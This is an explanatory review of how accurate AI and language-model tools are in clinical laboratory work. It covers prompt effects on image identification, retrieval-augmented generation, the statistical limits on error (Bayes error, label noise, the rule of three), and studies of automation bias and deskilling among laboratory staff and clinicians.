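Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Five Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured how the wording of a prompt affected the way five AI tools identified cells and organisms in 177 microscope images. The tools all dated from late 2024 and accepted both images and text. The images came from Taiwanese proficiency tests, which laboratories take to check their own competence, and an arrow marked the cell or organism to identify. One prompt listed 20 possible answers, while another asked only what the image showed.

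All five models did better with an open question than with a list of possible answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of them, rose from 67.2% to 78.5% correct, and ChatGPT-4o rose from 60.5% to 72.3%. Licensed technologists scored close to 100% on the same images. Yang and colleagues suspect that the irrelevant options in the list interfered. They asked about each image only once per prompt, so they could not measure how much the answers vary by chance. A laboratory that wants to use such a model should therefore repeatedly test the exact prompt it will use.

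Accuracy also depended on the type of image. With the open question, Gemini identified 46 of 50 urine images (92.0%), 37 of 49 parasite images (75.5%) and 50 of 78 blood smears (64.1%). The total is 133 of 177, or 75.1%, so the published overall figure of 78.5% seems slightly too high. When the prompt asked for a description before the answer, the best models improved by 8 to 12% on blood smears but hardly at all on the other images.

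Leaving information out of the prompt can do as much damage as poor wording. When Ye and colleagues removed the clinician's suspected diagnosis, the share of cases in which the model's first diagnosis was correct fell sharply:

| | With suspected diagnosis | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 79% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 92% | 77% |
| Grok 4 | 89% | 72% |

The suspected diagnosis can also mislead a model. Grok 4 agreed with the clinician in 96 of the 100 cases but was right in only 89, so it repeated a wrong suspicion at least seven times. DeepSeek R1 agreed with the clinician in 80 cases and was right in 92, so at least 12 times it gave a correct diagnosis the clinician had not suspected. All these percentages are probably higher than in routine work, because the test included only patients whose blood counts showed a characteristic pattern.

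Wording also matters when patients ask a chatbot about their results. KFF Health News describes a small study in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answered patients' questions about a clinical note well, but the way patients framed the questions made a difference. Lippi and Plebani (2025), in *Lights and shadows of artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine*, also warn that different AI tools may give inconsistent answers to the same clinical question.

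### Results by model generation

| Study | Models | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies | GPT-4 | Simulated contamination | Trained staff did better |
| D'Urso and colleagues, pilot | Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25 reports | 100%, 93.2% and 91.5% accurate |
| D'Urso and colleagues, main test | Claude 3 Opus | 100 reports | No errors found |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash and four other tools | 177 images | Best model 78.5% correct |
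| Qi | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 | 200 tumor-marker reports | Scores and hallucination rates differed by model |
| Liu | Five models current at the time | 120 urinalysis reports | Several did well, but hallucinations remained |
| Ye and colleagues | GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1 | 100 blood counts | 93%, 89% and 92% of diagnoses right |

The table does not show how fast the models are improving, because every study used a different task. Newer models usually do better on the same task. Abusoglu and colleagues, for example, asked chatbots 60 questions about laboratory errors, and ChatGPT-4 clearly outperformed ChatGPT-3.5 on several parts of the test. But GPT-5, two generations newer than ChatGPT-3.5, still invented facts about analyzers.

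Published tests lag behind the models, and error rates for those of 2026 are still scarce. One preprint, *Claim-Level Transparency Analysis of LLM-Generated Diagnostic Reports*, covers Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote reports on the blood results of 36 patients, and software split the text into 3,035 separate claims, or about 21 per report. Counting claims gives the error rate a clear denominator, but a low rate per claim can still mean errors in many reports. If 1% of claims were false and the errors were spread at random, about one report in five would contain at least one.

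### What a score of 100% leaves open

It is often unclear what an accuracy figure measures. In the Italian pilot, GPT-4's 93.2% cannot be a share of the 25 reports, because each report would account for 4%. It must refer to smaller units, such as single statements, or to an average score. The same reasoning applies to the hallucination rates of 4.3% for GPT-4 and 5.1% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Even if the chatbot made no mistakes on the 100 reports in the main test, its true error rate could be as high as about 3% of reports. Only five of the reports contained critical results, which require immediate action, so the test gives little idea of how often the chatbot would get the most dangerous cases wrong.

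The score also depends on what the reviewers accepted. The chatbot called for urgent treatment for a 65-year-old man with a glucose of 55 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. D'Urso and colleagues list the same glucose value for a 30-year-old man, but the chatbot wrote that none of his results was immediately dangerous. Either the reviewers accepted two contradictory comments, or the paper misprints the second man's results. A misprint is quite possible, since six of his values are identical to the first man's and his white cell count differs between the text and the table.

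Some of the chatbot's comments were also too vague to be wrong, such as "some values suggest the need for prompt medical evaluation". Ye and colleagues were stricter and counted generic advice as an error when it ignored the patient's results. Grok 4 made this error nine times.

The setting was also favorable because the instructions restricted the chatbot to explaining the results and forbade it to diagnose. The letter *Stratifying Errors in Anthropic's Chatbot Claude–Simplified Pathology Reports* classifies the mistakes the same model made when it rewrote pathology reports for patients without special instructions. A vendor may also update or replace a model after the test. D'Urso and colleagues caution that the perfect score may not last in large-scale use.

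Patient satisfaction does not show that a chatbot interprets results correctly, because patients can judge whether an explanation is clear much better than whether it is correct. Of 70 people who rated the Italian chatbot, 90% were positive. In the same survey, 7% said they might rely on the chatbot in future without consulting a physician.

### Giving the model the laboratory's own documents

A laboratory can reduce some of these errors by supplying facts that the model would otherwise have to guess. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which typically works as follows:

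1. The laboratory collects approved documents, such as its reference intervals, analyzer manuals and procedures, and software splits them into short passages.
2. The software converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar passages get similar numbers.
3. When a report arrives, the software searches for the passages that fit it best, such as the potassium limits for adult men and a note on hemolysis.
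4. It adds these passages to the prompt and instructs the model to rely on them.
5. The model writes the comment and can cite the passage behind each statement, so that a person can check it.

The prompt for the man with a potassium of 5.2 now contains the laboratory's limit of 5.3. The model still generates text as before, but the added limit makes 5.3 the number most likely to appear in the comment.

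Early evidence for retrieval is encouraging. According to Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, Wang and colleagues found that a system with retrieval was better at identifying normal ranges and the factors that affect a result than comparable systems without it. Nanua and colleagues used retrieval to answer questions about US laboratory regulations from the text of the regulations. Ye and colleagues recommend retrieval from guidelines and instrument manuals to address GPT-5's mistakes about analyzers, but they did not test it.

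D'Urso and colleagues, by contrast, attributed their chatbot's perfect score partly to its lack of access to external data. The two views are compatible. The Italian reports came with reference intervals, so the chatbot had little to look up, but an ordinary report does not explain how an analyzer corrects its white cell count.

Retrieval depends on the accuracy of the laboratory's documents. If the laboratory buys a new analyzer and forgets to update its reference intervals, the model will repeat the old ones and cite an official document for them, which makes the error more convincing. The search may also find the wrong passage, such as the limits for children when the patient is an adult. Even with the right passage, the model can misread a number, as DeepSeek R1 did. It is safer to let ordinary software decide whether a value is high or low and use the model only for the wording. Retrieval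 also doesn't protect privacy if the laboratory sends patients' results to an outside company's model.

Retrieval also cannot supply information that the documents do not contain, such as which tablets the man takes, so if a model attributes his potassium level to a drug, that explanation is still a guess.

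## Why is no AI system free of error?

Better training could probably correct a prostate model that grades most cancers too high, and a document search can give a language model the reference limit it would otherwise guess. Other errors would remain in even the best possible system, because its input data do not always determine the right answer. Even if a system made no errors, testing could not prove it.

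### When sound and faulty results look the same

Suppose software gives every result a suspicion score. The scores of sound results follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of faulty results have the same spread but a mean of 3. If sound and faulty results are equally common, a score of 1.5 is equally likely to come from either group, so the best rule is to hold every result that scores above 1.5. This rule holds 6.7% of the sound results, because that share of a normal distribution lies more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. By symmetry, it releases 6.7% of the faulty ones. Its overall error rate is therefore 6.7%, and no other rule that uses only this score can have a lower one.

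This minimum is called the Bayes error. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, define it as the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given distribution of data. For two classes it is

Bayes error = the average, over all cases, of the smaller of q and 1 − q,

where q is the probability that a case with exactly these data is faulty. If 20 of every 100 results with a certain score are faulty, the best rule releases all 100 and is wrong about 20 of them. More training data or a larger network can bring a model closer to the Bayes error but never below it.

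New information can lower the limit itself. If the laboratory adds a second, independent measurement that separates the two groups equally well, the distance between them grows from 3 to about 4.2 standard deviations (3 × √2), and the minimum error falls from 6.7% to 1.7%. For some tasks, the limit is already close to zero. Ushio and colleagues cite an image model that sorted 10,000 everyday photographs into two classes with only five mistakes, an error rate of 0.05%.

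A laboratory cannot remove the overlap by moving the threshold, but it can choose which kind of error to make:

| Threshold | Sound results held | Faulty results released | All errors, if both are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 0.6% | 15.7% |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 9.1% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 30.9% | 15.7% |

The threshold with the fewest errors is often a bad choice. If only 1% of results are faulty, that threshold rises to about 3.03. The overall error rate is then 0.63%, but the software releases 51% of the faulty results. This threshold makes sense only if a false release does no more harm than a false hold. If a false release is 99 times as harmful, the best threshold goes back to 1.5. Out of 10,000 results, the laboratory would then release 7 faulty ones and hold 661 sound ones.

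### Noisy measurements and missing facts

Some of the overlap arises before the software receives any data. An analyzer can give different values for the same sample within a short time, and the amount of a substance in a person's blood fluctuates around a personal set point, as *What's in a number* explains. According to *A Risk Assessment of the Jaffe vs Enzymatic Method for Creatinine Measurement*, the closer the true value is to a decision limit, the more likely random error is to put the result on the wrong side.

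If the upper limit for potassium is 5.3 mmol/L and an analyzer's random error has a standard deviation of 0.1 mmol/L, a patient with a true value of 5.1 will get a result above the limit 2.3% of the time. A patient with a true value of 5.25 will get one 31% of the time. Averaging four measurements halves the random error and reduces the 31% to 16%. Averaging does not reduce bias, because an analyzer that reads 0.1 too high will do so all four times.

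A model that combines several measurements also combines their errors. *Analytical Validation of a Serum Biomarker Signature* describes a way to estimate this effect in a five-protein blood test for pancreatic cancer. The investigators simulated 1,000 versions of each patient's results by randomly shifting every value by an amount typical of its measurement error. They then recalculated the score for each version and counted how often the verdict changed. A laboratory could use the same method to find patients whose verdict depends on random measurement error.

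Normal variation in blood test values can make a model much less accurate. In *Everything is Varied*, Campagner, Famiglini and colleagues (2022) trained seven common types of model to recognize COVID-19 from the routine blood tests of 1,422 hospital emergency department patients. They then randomly shifted the values of the patients held out for testing, by about as much as normal biological and analytical variation would. The best accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, no better than tossing a coin.

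Most of that loss was avoidable. When Campagner and colleagues trained a model on 100 randomly shifted copies of each patient's results, it reached 79% on the shifted test data. The standard models had evidently relied on exact values that would not recur if the same patient gave blood again. The original fall was probably also larger than a laboratory would see, because the simulation added variation to real measurements that already contained some. The sepsis model that Yesil and colleagues tested was much less sensitive to measurement error.

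Missing facts, like overlapping scores, make some errors unavoidable. Suppose two men have identical results, including a potassium of 5.2, but one takes a drug that raises potassium and the other has early kidney disease. A model that receives only the results cannot tell the two men apart, so any single explanation it gives will be wrong for at least one of them. Similarly, if a nurse swaps the tubes of two patients with nearly identical blood counts, comparing the counts will not reveal the swap. A list of each man's drugs would help in the first case, but detecting the swap would require information from outside the blood count.

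### When the reference standard is wrong

If 2% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect system will score only 98% accuracy. Its measured sensitivity falls much further when faults are rare. In the laboratory with 10,000 results a day, 100 of them faulty, random errors in 2% of the labels would mark 2 faulty results as "sound" and 198 sound ones as "faulty". The reference standard would then list 296 results as faulty. A perfect system would flag only 98 of them, so its sensitivity would appear to be 33%.

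*The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations* (McHugh, Snyder and Yager, 2019) simulated the effect of wrong labels with 100 diseased and 100 healthy patients. When 5% of the labels were wrong at random, a test's measured sensitivity fell from 97.0% to 92.9% and its specificity from 85.0% to 79.4%, although the test itself had not changed. The paper concludes that even a perfect test could hardly achieve a measured sensitivity of 99% if the labels contain small amounts of error.

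Label errors can also make a system look better than it is, if the model has learned the same mistakes that the experts make. Random errors partly cancel out in a large training set, but a model will learn mistakes that the experts make consistently.

Large datasets do contain wrong labels. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, examined 736,083 photographs from a Chinese screening program for diabetic eye disease. Certified graders had labelled them, but most of the photographs they called healthy had been read only once. Measured against these labels, an AI system had a sensitivity of 79.6%. Ophthalmologists then re-read a random sample of the photographs on which the AI and the label disagreed, without knowing either verdict:

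| | Re-read | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label "diseased", AI "healthy" | 880 | 560 (63.6%) |
| Label "healthy", AI "diseased" | 2,710 | 140 (5.2%) |

Wang and colleagues estimated from this sample that about 1.2% of all labels were wrong. Correcting them raised the AI's sensitivity to 92.1% (the abstract gives 92.5%).

That figure is probably too high. Because the ophthalmologists re-read only disagreements, every label they corrected counted in the AI's favor. They did not re-read the 632,457 photographs that both the grader and the AI had called healthy. If 0.5% of those showed disease, the AI's sensitivity would be about 86%. The study shows convincingly that small label errors can distort a score, but a fair correction would also require re-reading a sample of the cases on which the grader and the AI agreed.

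A study of bone-marrow cells also found wrong labels. In Mori, Kaji and colleagues (2020), *Assessment of dysplasia in bone marrow smear with convolutional neural network*, two specialists labelled 1,797 cell images together, and the investigators trained a network on them. The specialists then reviewed the images on which the network disagreed with them and changed more than 10% of those labels. Unlike the ophthalmologists, they could see the network's answer, which may have influenced them. Mori and colleagues also note that there is no gold standard for these cell abnormalities, so nobody can be certain which label was right.

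Experts also often disagree. McHugh and colleagues describe a sepsis study in which three outside experts independently diagnosed 447 patients from their records. All three agreed with one another and with the hospital's doctors in only 290 cases (65%). In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumor cells. Without AI or time pressure, they were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points. Such an error can matter because one DNA sequencing method needs at least 25% tumor cells. If investigators treated one person's estimate as the truth, they would blame a model that counted correctly for much of that person's error.

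Measured reference values are usually more reliable than opinions, but their quality varies too. *Deep learning-enhanced dual-mode multiplexed optical sensor for point-of-care diagnostics of cardiovascular diseases* describes a sensor that classified three heart markers with accuracies of 100%, 95.5% and 92.9%. The reference method was fully automated for the first marker, partly automated for the second and manual for the third. The investigators suspect that errors in the manual method explain some of the difference. This is no more than a plausible guess, because the study had only a few dozen samples and the three markers are different substances.

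But disagreement between people doesn't show how well a machine could do. Ushio and colleagues discuss a set of shrunken photographs, each classified by about 50 people. An estimate of the Bayes error (the lowest error rate any model can achieve) based on those people's disagreement was higher than the error rate one model had achieved, so the estimate must have been too high. The shrunken photographs were harder to recognize than the originals, from which the official labels came.

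### Cases missing from the training data

A model learns little about cases that are rare in its training data. Suppose an unusual interference affects 1 in 10,000 reports. A training set of 6,382 reports, the number Zhu and colleagues used for their verification system, would have a 53% chance of containing no example of it (0.9999^6,382). But a laboratory that issues a million reports a year would encounter the interference about 100 times a year.

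The bone-marrow study shows how scarce examples can be. Mori and colleagues had categories for 24 kinds of cell abnormality but no images for five of them, including Auer rods, needle-like structures that can point to acute leukemia. For the abnormality they studied, a lack of granules in white cells, they had only 11 images of the most severe form. To compensate, they showed the network the rare images more often, each time rotated, shifted or resized. This helps the network recognize the same cells at a different angle, but it doesn't show the network any cells beyond those 11.

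Unusual combinations of features cause errors even when each feature is familiar. Of the nine cells with missing granules that the network misjudged most badly, it mistook six for immature cells. Immature cells resemble white cells whose nuclei have too few segments, an abnormality that often occurs together with missing granules.

Collecting more data helps with rare cases but not with overlap. But the number of samples needed rises steeply as cases become rarer. To expect 100 examples of something that affects 1 in 10,000 samples, a laboratory needs a million samples, and somebody has to find and label the 100. Investigators can simulate some faults instead, such as mix-ups, but only those they have thought of.

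### What a test without errors can prove

Suppose a system makes no mistakes in a test of n independent cases. If its true error rate is p, the probability of such a result is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For a small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a test of n cases finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Reviewers found no errors in the 100 Italian reports, so the error rate could still be as high as 3%. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad also do not treat that result as evidence of error-free performance in routine work. A larger test without errors would lower the bound, but never to zero. With 1,000 cases the bound would be 0.3%, and a laboratory would need about 1,300 cases without a mistake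 to show that a system errs less often than the 0.23% of results in St. Louis.

The evidence is much weaker for subgroups. The approximation no longer works for the five Italian reports with critical results, but the exact equation gives an upper bound of 45%. The chatbot could therefore misinterpret almost half of all critical reports and still have had a 5% chance of passing this part of the test.

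The cases must also be independent, so the tube-sorting robot's five runs on the same 1,000 tubes count as 1,000 cases, not 5,000. Reports from a single analyzer or ward may not be independent either, since one cause may affect them all. The rule also does not apply to kinds of cases that the test left out.

When a test does contain errors, the uncertainty is often larger than readers realize. *Classifier uncertainty* covers published classifiers tested on 8 to 350 cases. The plausible range for their sensitivity or specificity was often more than 20 percentage points wide and sometimes more than 60. For some, the data could not rule out performance worse than guessing.

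### Does an imperfect system need a human reviewer?

Lippi and Plebani argue that people still need to review the classifications of current AI tools because abnormal cells vary so much. Others argue more broadly that no AI system is free of error, so a person must check its work. AI does make errors in most laboratory tasks, but in some narrow tasks the error rate is so low that it hardly matters.

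Barcode reading also produces errors, although it relies on fixed rules rather than a trained model. In the Clinical Chemistry podcast *Patient Misidentifications Caused By Errors in Standard Bar Code Technology* (2010), Charles Hawker of the laboratory company ARUP puts the expected error rate of the usual laboratory barcode between 1 in 2.8 million and 1 in 37 million. Emory University found a much higher rate of about 1 in 84,000. Worn print heads had left white streaks in the bars on patients' wristbands, so some scanners read the wrong number.

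Even this error rate is far lower than that of typing. Corinne Fantz of Emory says that people get about 1 in 300 characters wrong, so they would mistype an eight-digit patient number about once in 38 attempts. If the hospital had had staff type in the numbers, it would have had over 2,000 times as many errors. Instead, it turned the labels 90 degrees in the printer, so that a streak ran across the bars and was immediately visible.

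Check digits, which the software calculates from the patient number and adds to the barcode, give further protection. One formula divides the number by 97 and appends the remainder. For 48213 the remainder is 4, so the barcode contains 4821304. If a scanner reads 4821804, the software rejects the scan because the remainder for 48218 is 9, not 4. But check digits cannot detect a correct label on the wrong tube, as an interviewee explains in CAP Today's *Catching ID errors where it*. *Reduction in Hospital-Wide Clinical Laboratory Specimen Identification Errors following Process Interventions* reports that institutions have found identification errors for 0.005 to 1.12% of patients and specimens. Even the lowest rate is about four times the misreading rate at Emory, so a hospital would usually gain more from better labelling at the bedside than from checking each scan again.

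The premise also applies to people. A technologist who sees only the suspicion score in the first example cannot get below an error rate of 6.7% either, and an analyzer's random error misleads people and software alike. Staff can do better if they have information that the software lacks, which they can get by phoning the ward to ask about a patient's drugs or by requesting a new sample. A second person who looks only at the same numbers has no such advantage.

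Review can add errors. Suppose an AI system misclassifies 2% of cell images, and a reviewer corrects half of these mistakes but also wrongly changes 3% of the correct answers. The error rate rises to 3.9%, because the AI's remaining mistakes affect 1% of all images and the reviewer's new mistakes affect 2.9%. The review would reduce errors only if the reviewer wrongly changed fewer than about 1% of the correct answers.

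Even a review that reduces errors may not be worth the staff time and delay. In the laboratory with 10,000 results a day, the software released 9,722, of which 20 were faulty. Checking each released result for one minute would take staff 162 hours a day and delay some sound results. If staff found half of the faulty results, they would spend about 16 hours for each one found. If they found only 2, they would spend 81 hours for each. That much work may be justified for a blood group before a transfusion, where a mistake can kill, but hardly for a routine vitamin D level.

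## Do laboratory staff catch the errors that AI makes?

Laboratory staff catch some of an AI system's errors, but they also overrule it when it is right. Farrell measured the balance in *Decision support or autonomous artificial intelligence?* (2021), an experiment on wrong blood in tube. A neural network compared patients' electrolytes, urea and creatinine with their results from the previous seven days and predicted whether both sets came from the same person. Staff volunteers then looked at the prediction and the results and made the final decision on 510 sets. The network did better without them:

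| | Network alone | Staff supervising the network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 81.2% |
| Sensitivity | 90.6% | 73.7% |
| Specificity | 94.5% | 88.6% |
| Errors in 510 sets | about 38 | about 96 |

Half of the sets were simulated mix-ups. The supervising staff missed about 67 of them, while the network alone missed 24. The staff also raised about 29 false alarms, compared with the network's 14.

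The network made only 38 errors, but staff ended up with 96, so they must have wrongly overruled it at least 58 times. If they also corrected half of its mistakes, they must have wrongly overruled it 77 times. Either way, most of their errors came from trusting the network too little.

Earlier tests also found that people did worse than software at this kind of task. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control* describes two by Strylewicz and Doctor, who altered glucose and HbA1c (average blood sugar) results to imitate mix-ups. In one test, the software reached an AUC of 0.79 and the best expert reached 0.73. In the other, it beat 7 of 11 laboratory experts and did no worse than the other four. Neither test measured how well experts supervise such software. A replication of Farrell's experiment is also hard to find, so the size of the effect he found is uncertain.

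The high share of mix-ups may also have put the volunteers at a disadvantage. Staff who are used to mix-ups being rare would naturally doubt a network that flags half of all sets, which would explain why sensitivity suffered more than specificity. In routine work, that doubt would usually be justified, because at a mix-up rate of 1 in 1,000 this network would raise about 60 false alarms for each mix-up it found. Staff could also respond to an alert in ways the volunteers could not, such as asking the ward for a new sample. The experiment is good evidence that people detect mix-ups from these numbers less well than the network does, but it does not show that a laboratory should reject every sample the network flags.

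### Right and wrong advice on tissue slides

In pathology, studies have mostly looked for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, asked 11 pathologists to tell two kinds of liver cancer apart on 80 slides. The distinction matters because a liver transplant is a common treatment for one kind and often unsuitable for the other. Each pathologist read every slide once with a neural network's advice and once without, at least two weeks apart.

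Overall, the advice made little difference. The pathologists were right in 790 of 880 readings without it (89.8%) and in 804 with it (91.4%), a gain that could be due to chance. But this average hides two large effects in opposite directions:

| | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier tumors (grades 1 and 2) | 91.7% correct | 98.2% | 65.4% |
| Hardest tumors (grade 3) | 76.0% correct | 94.7% | 31.0% |

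The fall from 76% to 31% probably exaggerates the harm, because the slides the network got wrong may have been harder for the pathologists too. Kiani and colleagues made a fairer comparison by looking at the same slides with and without advice, using odds (the ratio of right to wrong answers). Wrong advice cut the odds of a correct diagnosis to about a quarter of what they were without advice, and correct advice multiplied them by 4.3.

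A pathologist who is right 76% of the time has odds of 76 to 24, or 3.2, of being right. Wrong advice would cut those odds to a quarter, or 0.8, which lowers accuracy to about 44%. Correct advice would raise the same pathologist's accuracy to about 93%. By this rough calculation, advice on the hardest slides does more good than harm only if the network is right on at least 65% of them. The pathologists might have resisted wrong advice better in daily work, where they would also have had the patient's history and additional stains.

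Rosbach and colleagues tried to separate automation bias from ordinary mistakes. They had 28 pathology staff estimate the share of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI system's estimate in view. They looked for cases in which someone's first estimate was on the correct side of the 25% threshold for DNA sequencing but the second followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or 7%.

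This 7% understates how often wrong advice misleads people, because the 560 estimates include those for which the AI was right. But some of the 38 estimates might have changed anyway. Nobody in the experiment repeated the task without AI, so it is unclear how much estimates vary over two weeks.

In 29 other cases, the AI's advice moved a wrong estimate to the correct side of the threshold. The advice therefore did slightly more harm than good in deciding whether a sample was fit for sequencing, although the difference could be due to chance. The estimates still became more accurate on average, and without time pressure the mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

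Both results are possible because people tend to settle between their own estimate and the machine's. Psychologists call this anchoring and measure it as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

Suppose 20% of the cells in a sample are tumor cells. A pathologist estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30%. The pathologist has moved halfway toward the AI's estimate, a weight of 0.5, and the laboratory now sequences a sample that contains too few tumor cells. On another image, where the true share is 60%, the pathologist first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 70% and settles on 55%. That is 15 points closer to the truth, but the decision stays the same because 40% was already enough for sequencing.

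In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same experiment and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the person's own first estimate did. Experienced staff relied on the AI less, as did people who had been more confident when working alone. But people who were more confident when working with the AI relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence after seeing the AI's answer is a poor sign that the answer is right.

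For half of the images, the participants had only ten seconds per image. Time pressure made them rely on the AI more, but it did not lead to more cases of automation bias, with 19 in each half. In those cases, the estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. This difference may well be due to chance, because there were so few cases and the values varied so widely. A ten-second countdown is also unlike the usual pressure in a laboratory, which comes from a long queue of specimens.

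### Does experience protect against wrong advice?

The clearest figures on experience come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting the ratings, but the investigators had made the suggestions up. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

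| Radiologists | Correct ratings with correct suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists misread more than half the cases in which the AI's suggestion was wrong. The effect is probably smaller in practice, where readings have consequences and few systems are wrong 30% of the time.

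Experience helped more in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, with and without an AI that raised some false alarms. Of 30 scans with false alarms, the inexperienced readers rated 19 as unremarkable without AI but only 7 with it. The very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. Experience may have helped more here because the AI marked a specific spot, which a reader who knows the normal variants of an artery can check directly. A rating of overall suspicion gives no single spot to check. But the study had only three readers at each level of experience, so the result may also reflect who happened to take part.

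Teaching people about AI may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI. Those given a language model's suggestions with deliberate errors added still reasoned less accurately than those given the unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect without removing it. In another experiment, physicians followed wrong advice about as readily when they believed it came from a human expert as when they believed it came from AI. Laboratory staff who ask a colleague for a second opinion therefore run a similar risk.

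### Errors that nothing points out

In these experiments, people judged an answer that the AI gave them. But when software releases a faulty result without a flag, staff have no warning to examine, and the lack of one may reassure them.

An eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews tested ten British breast-screening readers on 60 examinations. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI's prompts and 39% with them. The investigators tested few readers and deliberately included many AI errors, but the drop is large. If a similar effect occurs in laboratories, staff using AI would find fewer of the faulty results it overlooks than they would without it.

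Real errors are also much rarer than those in the experiments. In the laboratory with 10,000 results a day, one in 486 results the software released was faulty. Someone who checked 300 of those results a day would see about three faulty ones in a five-day week. By comparison, the advice was wrong in 16% of the assisted readings in Kiani's study and for 30% of the later mammograms in Dratsch's. None of these studies measured how well people watch for an error that occurs once in several hundred cases.

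Evidence from aviation gives some reason to worry that laboratory staff will miss AI errors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Casner and colleagues which found that pilots' minds wander more when automation does the flying. A technologist's mind may also wander while approving hundreds of sound results in a row. Reviewers also get little chance to improve, because they usually don't hear about the faulty results they miss.

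However, the best evidence on rare findings in medicine favors AI. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez describes, 105,934 women had either AI-supported mammography or the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. Cancers that came to light before the next screening numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference small enough to be chance. There should have been more of these cancers with AI if it had made radiologists careless about the ones it missed. Any loss of vigilance was evidently too small to cancel the benefit. The trial compared AI support with two human readers, so it cannot show whether the AI would have done better or worse alone.

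### Loss of skill

Staff who rely on AI every day may gradually get worse at the work they are supposed to check. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI, before and after their four Polish centers introduced it to help find adenomas. According to Sánchez, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the AI arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after.

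Critics doubt that this shows a loss of skill. Margondai and colleagues object that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and that the number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly. The review *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* disagrees with the first objection, saying that the differences between patients should have made detection more likely in the later period. The decline persisted when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for several such differences. Still, three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have paid less attention on days without AI, in which case the problem would be easier to reverse.

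In aviation research, pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual skills but get worse at diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. In a laboratory, this would mean that technologists could still prepare a good blood smear but would be slower to recognize an unusual cell, or to suspect the analyzer when a result makes no sense. Margondai and colleagues also cite more reassuring evidence from analyses of more than 100 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' problem-solving skills. But those students still practiced solving problems themselves, whereas a technologist who sees only the cells that AI could not classify gets less practice with the rest.

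### When both make the same error

A second check works best if the person and the AI fail on different cases. Let a be the AI's error rate, h the person's error rate, and r the correlation between their errors. If an error by one makes an error by the other no more likely, r is 0. Then

P(both wrong) = a·h + r·√(a(1 − a)·h(1 − h)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the additional overlap from a tendency to fail on the same cases. If the AI errs on 5% of cases and staff on 10%, both are wrong on 0.5% of cases when r is 0. When r is 0.3, both are wrong on 2.5% of cases, five times as many. If only two answers are possible, staff can't find these shared errors by comparing their answers with the AI's, because the answers match.

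Laboratory staff and AI make some of the same errors, partly because they work from the same evidence. A badly stained slide misleads both, as does a potassium value that looks normal but came from another patient's tube. A model trained on labels made by laboratory staff may also have learned their mistakes.

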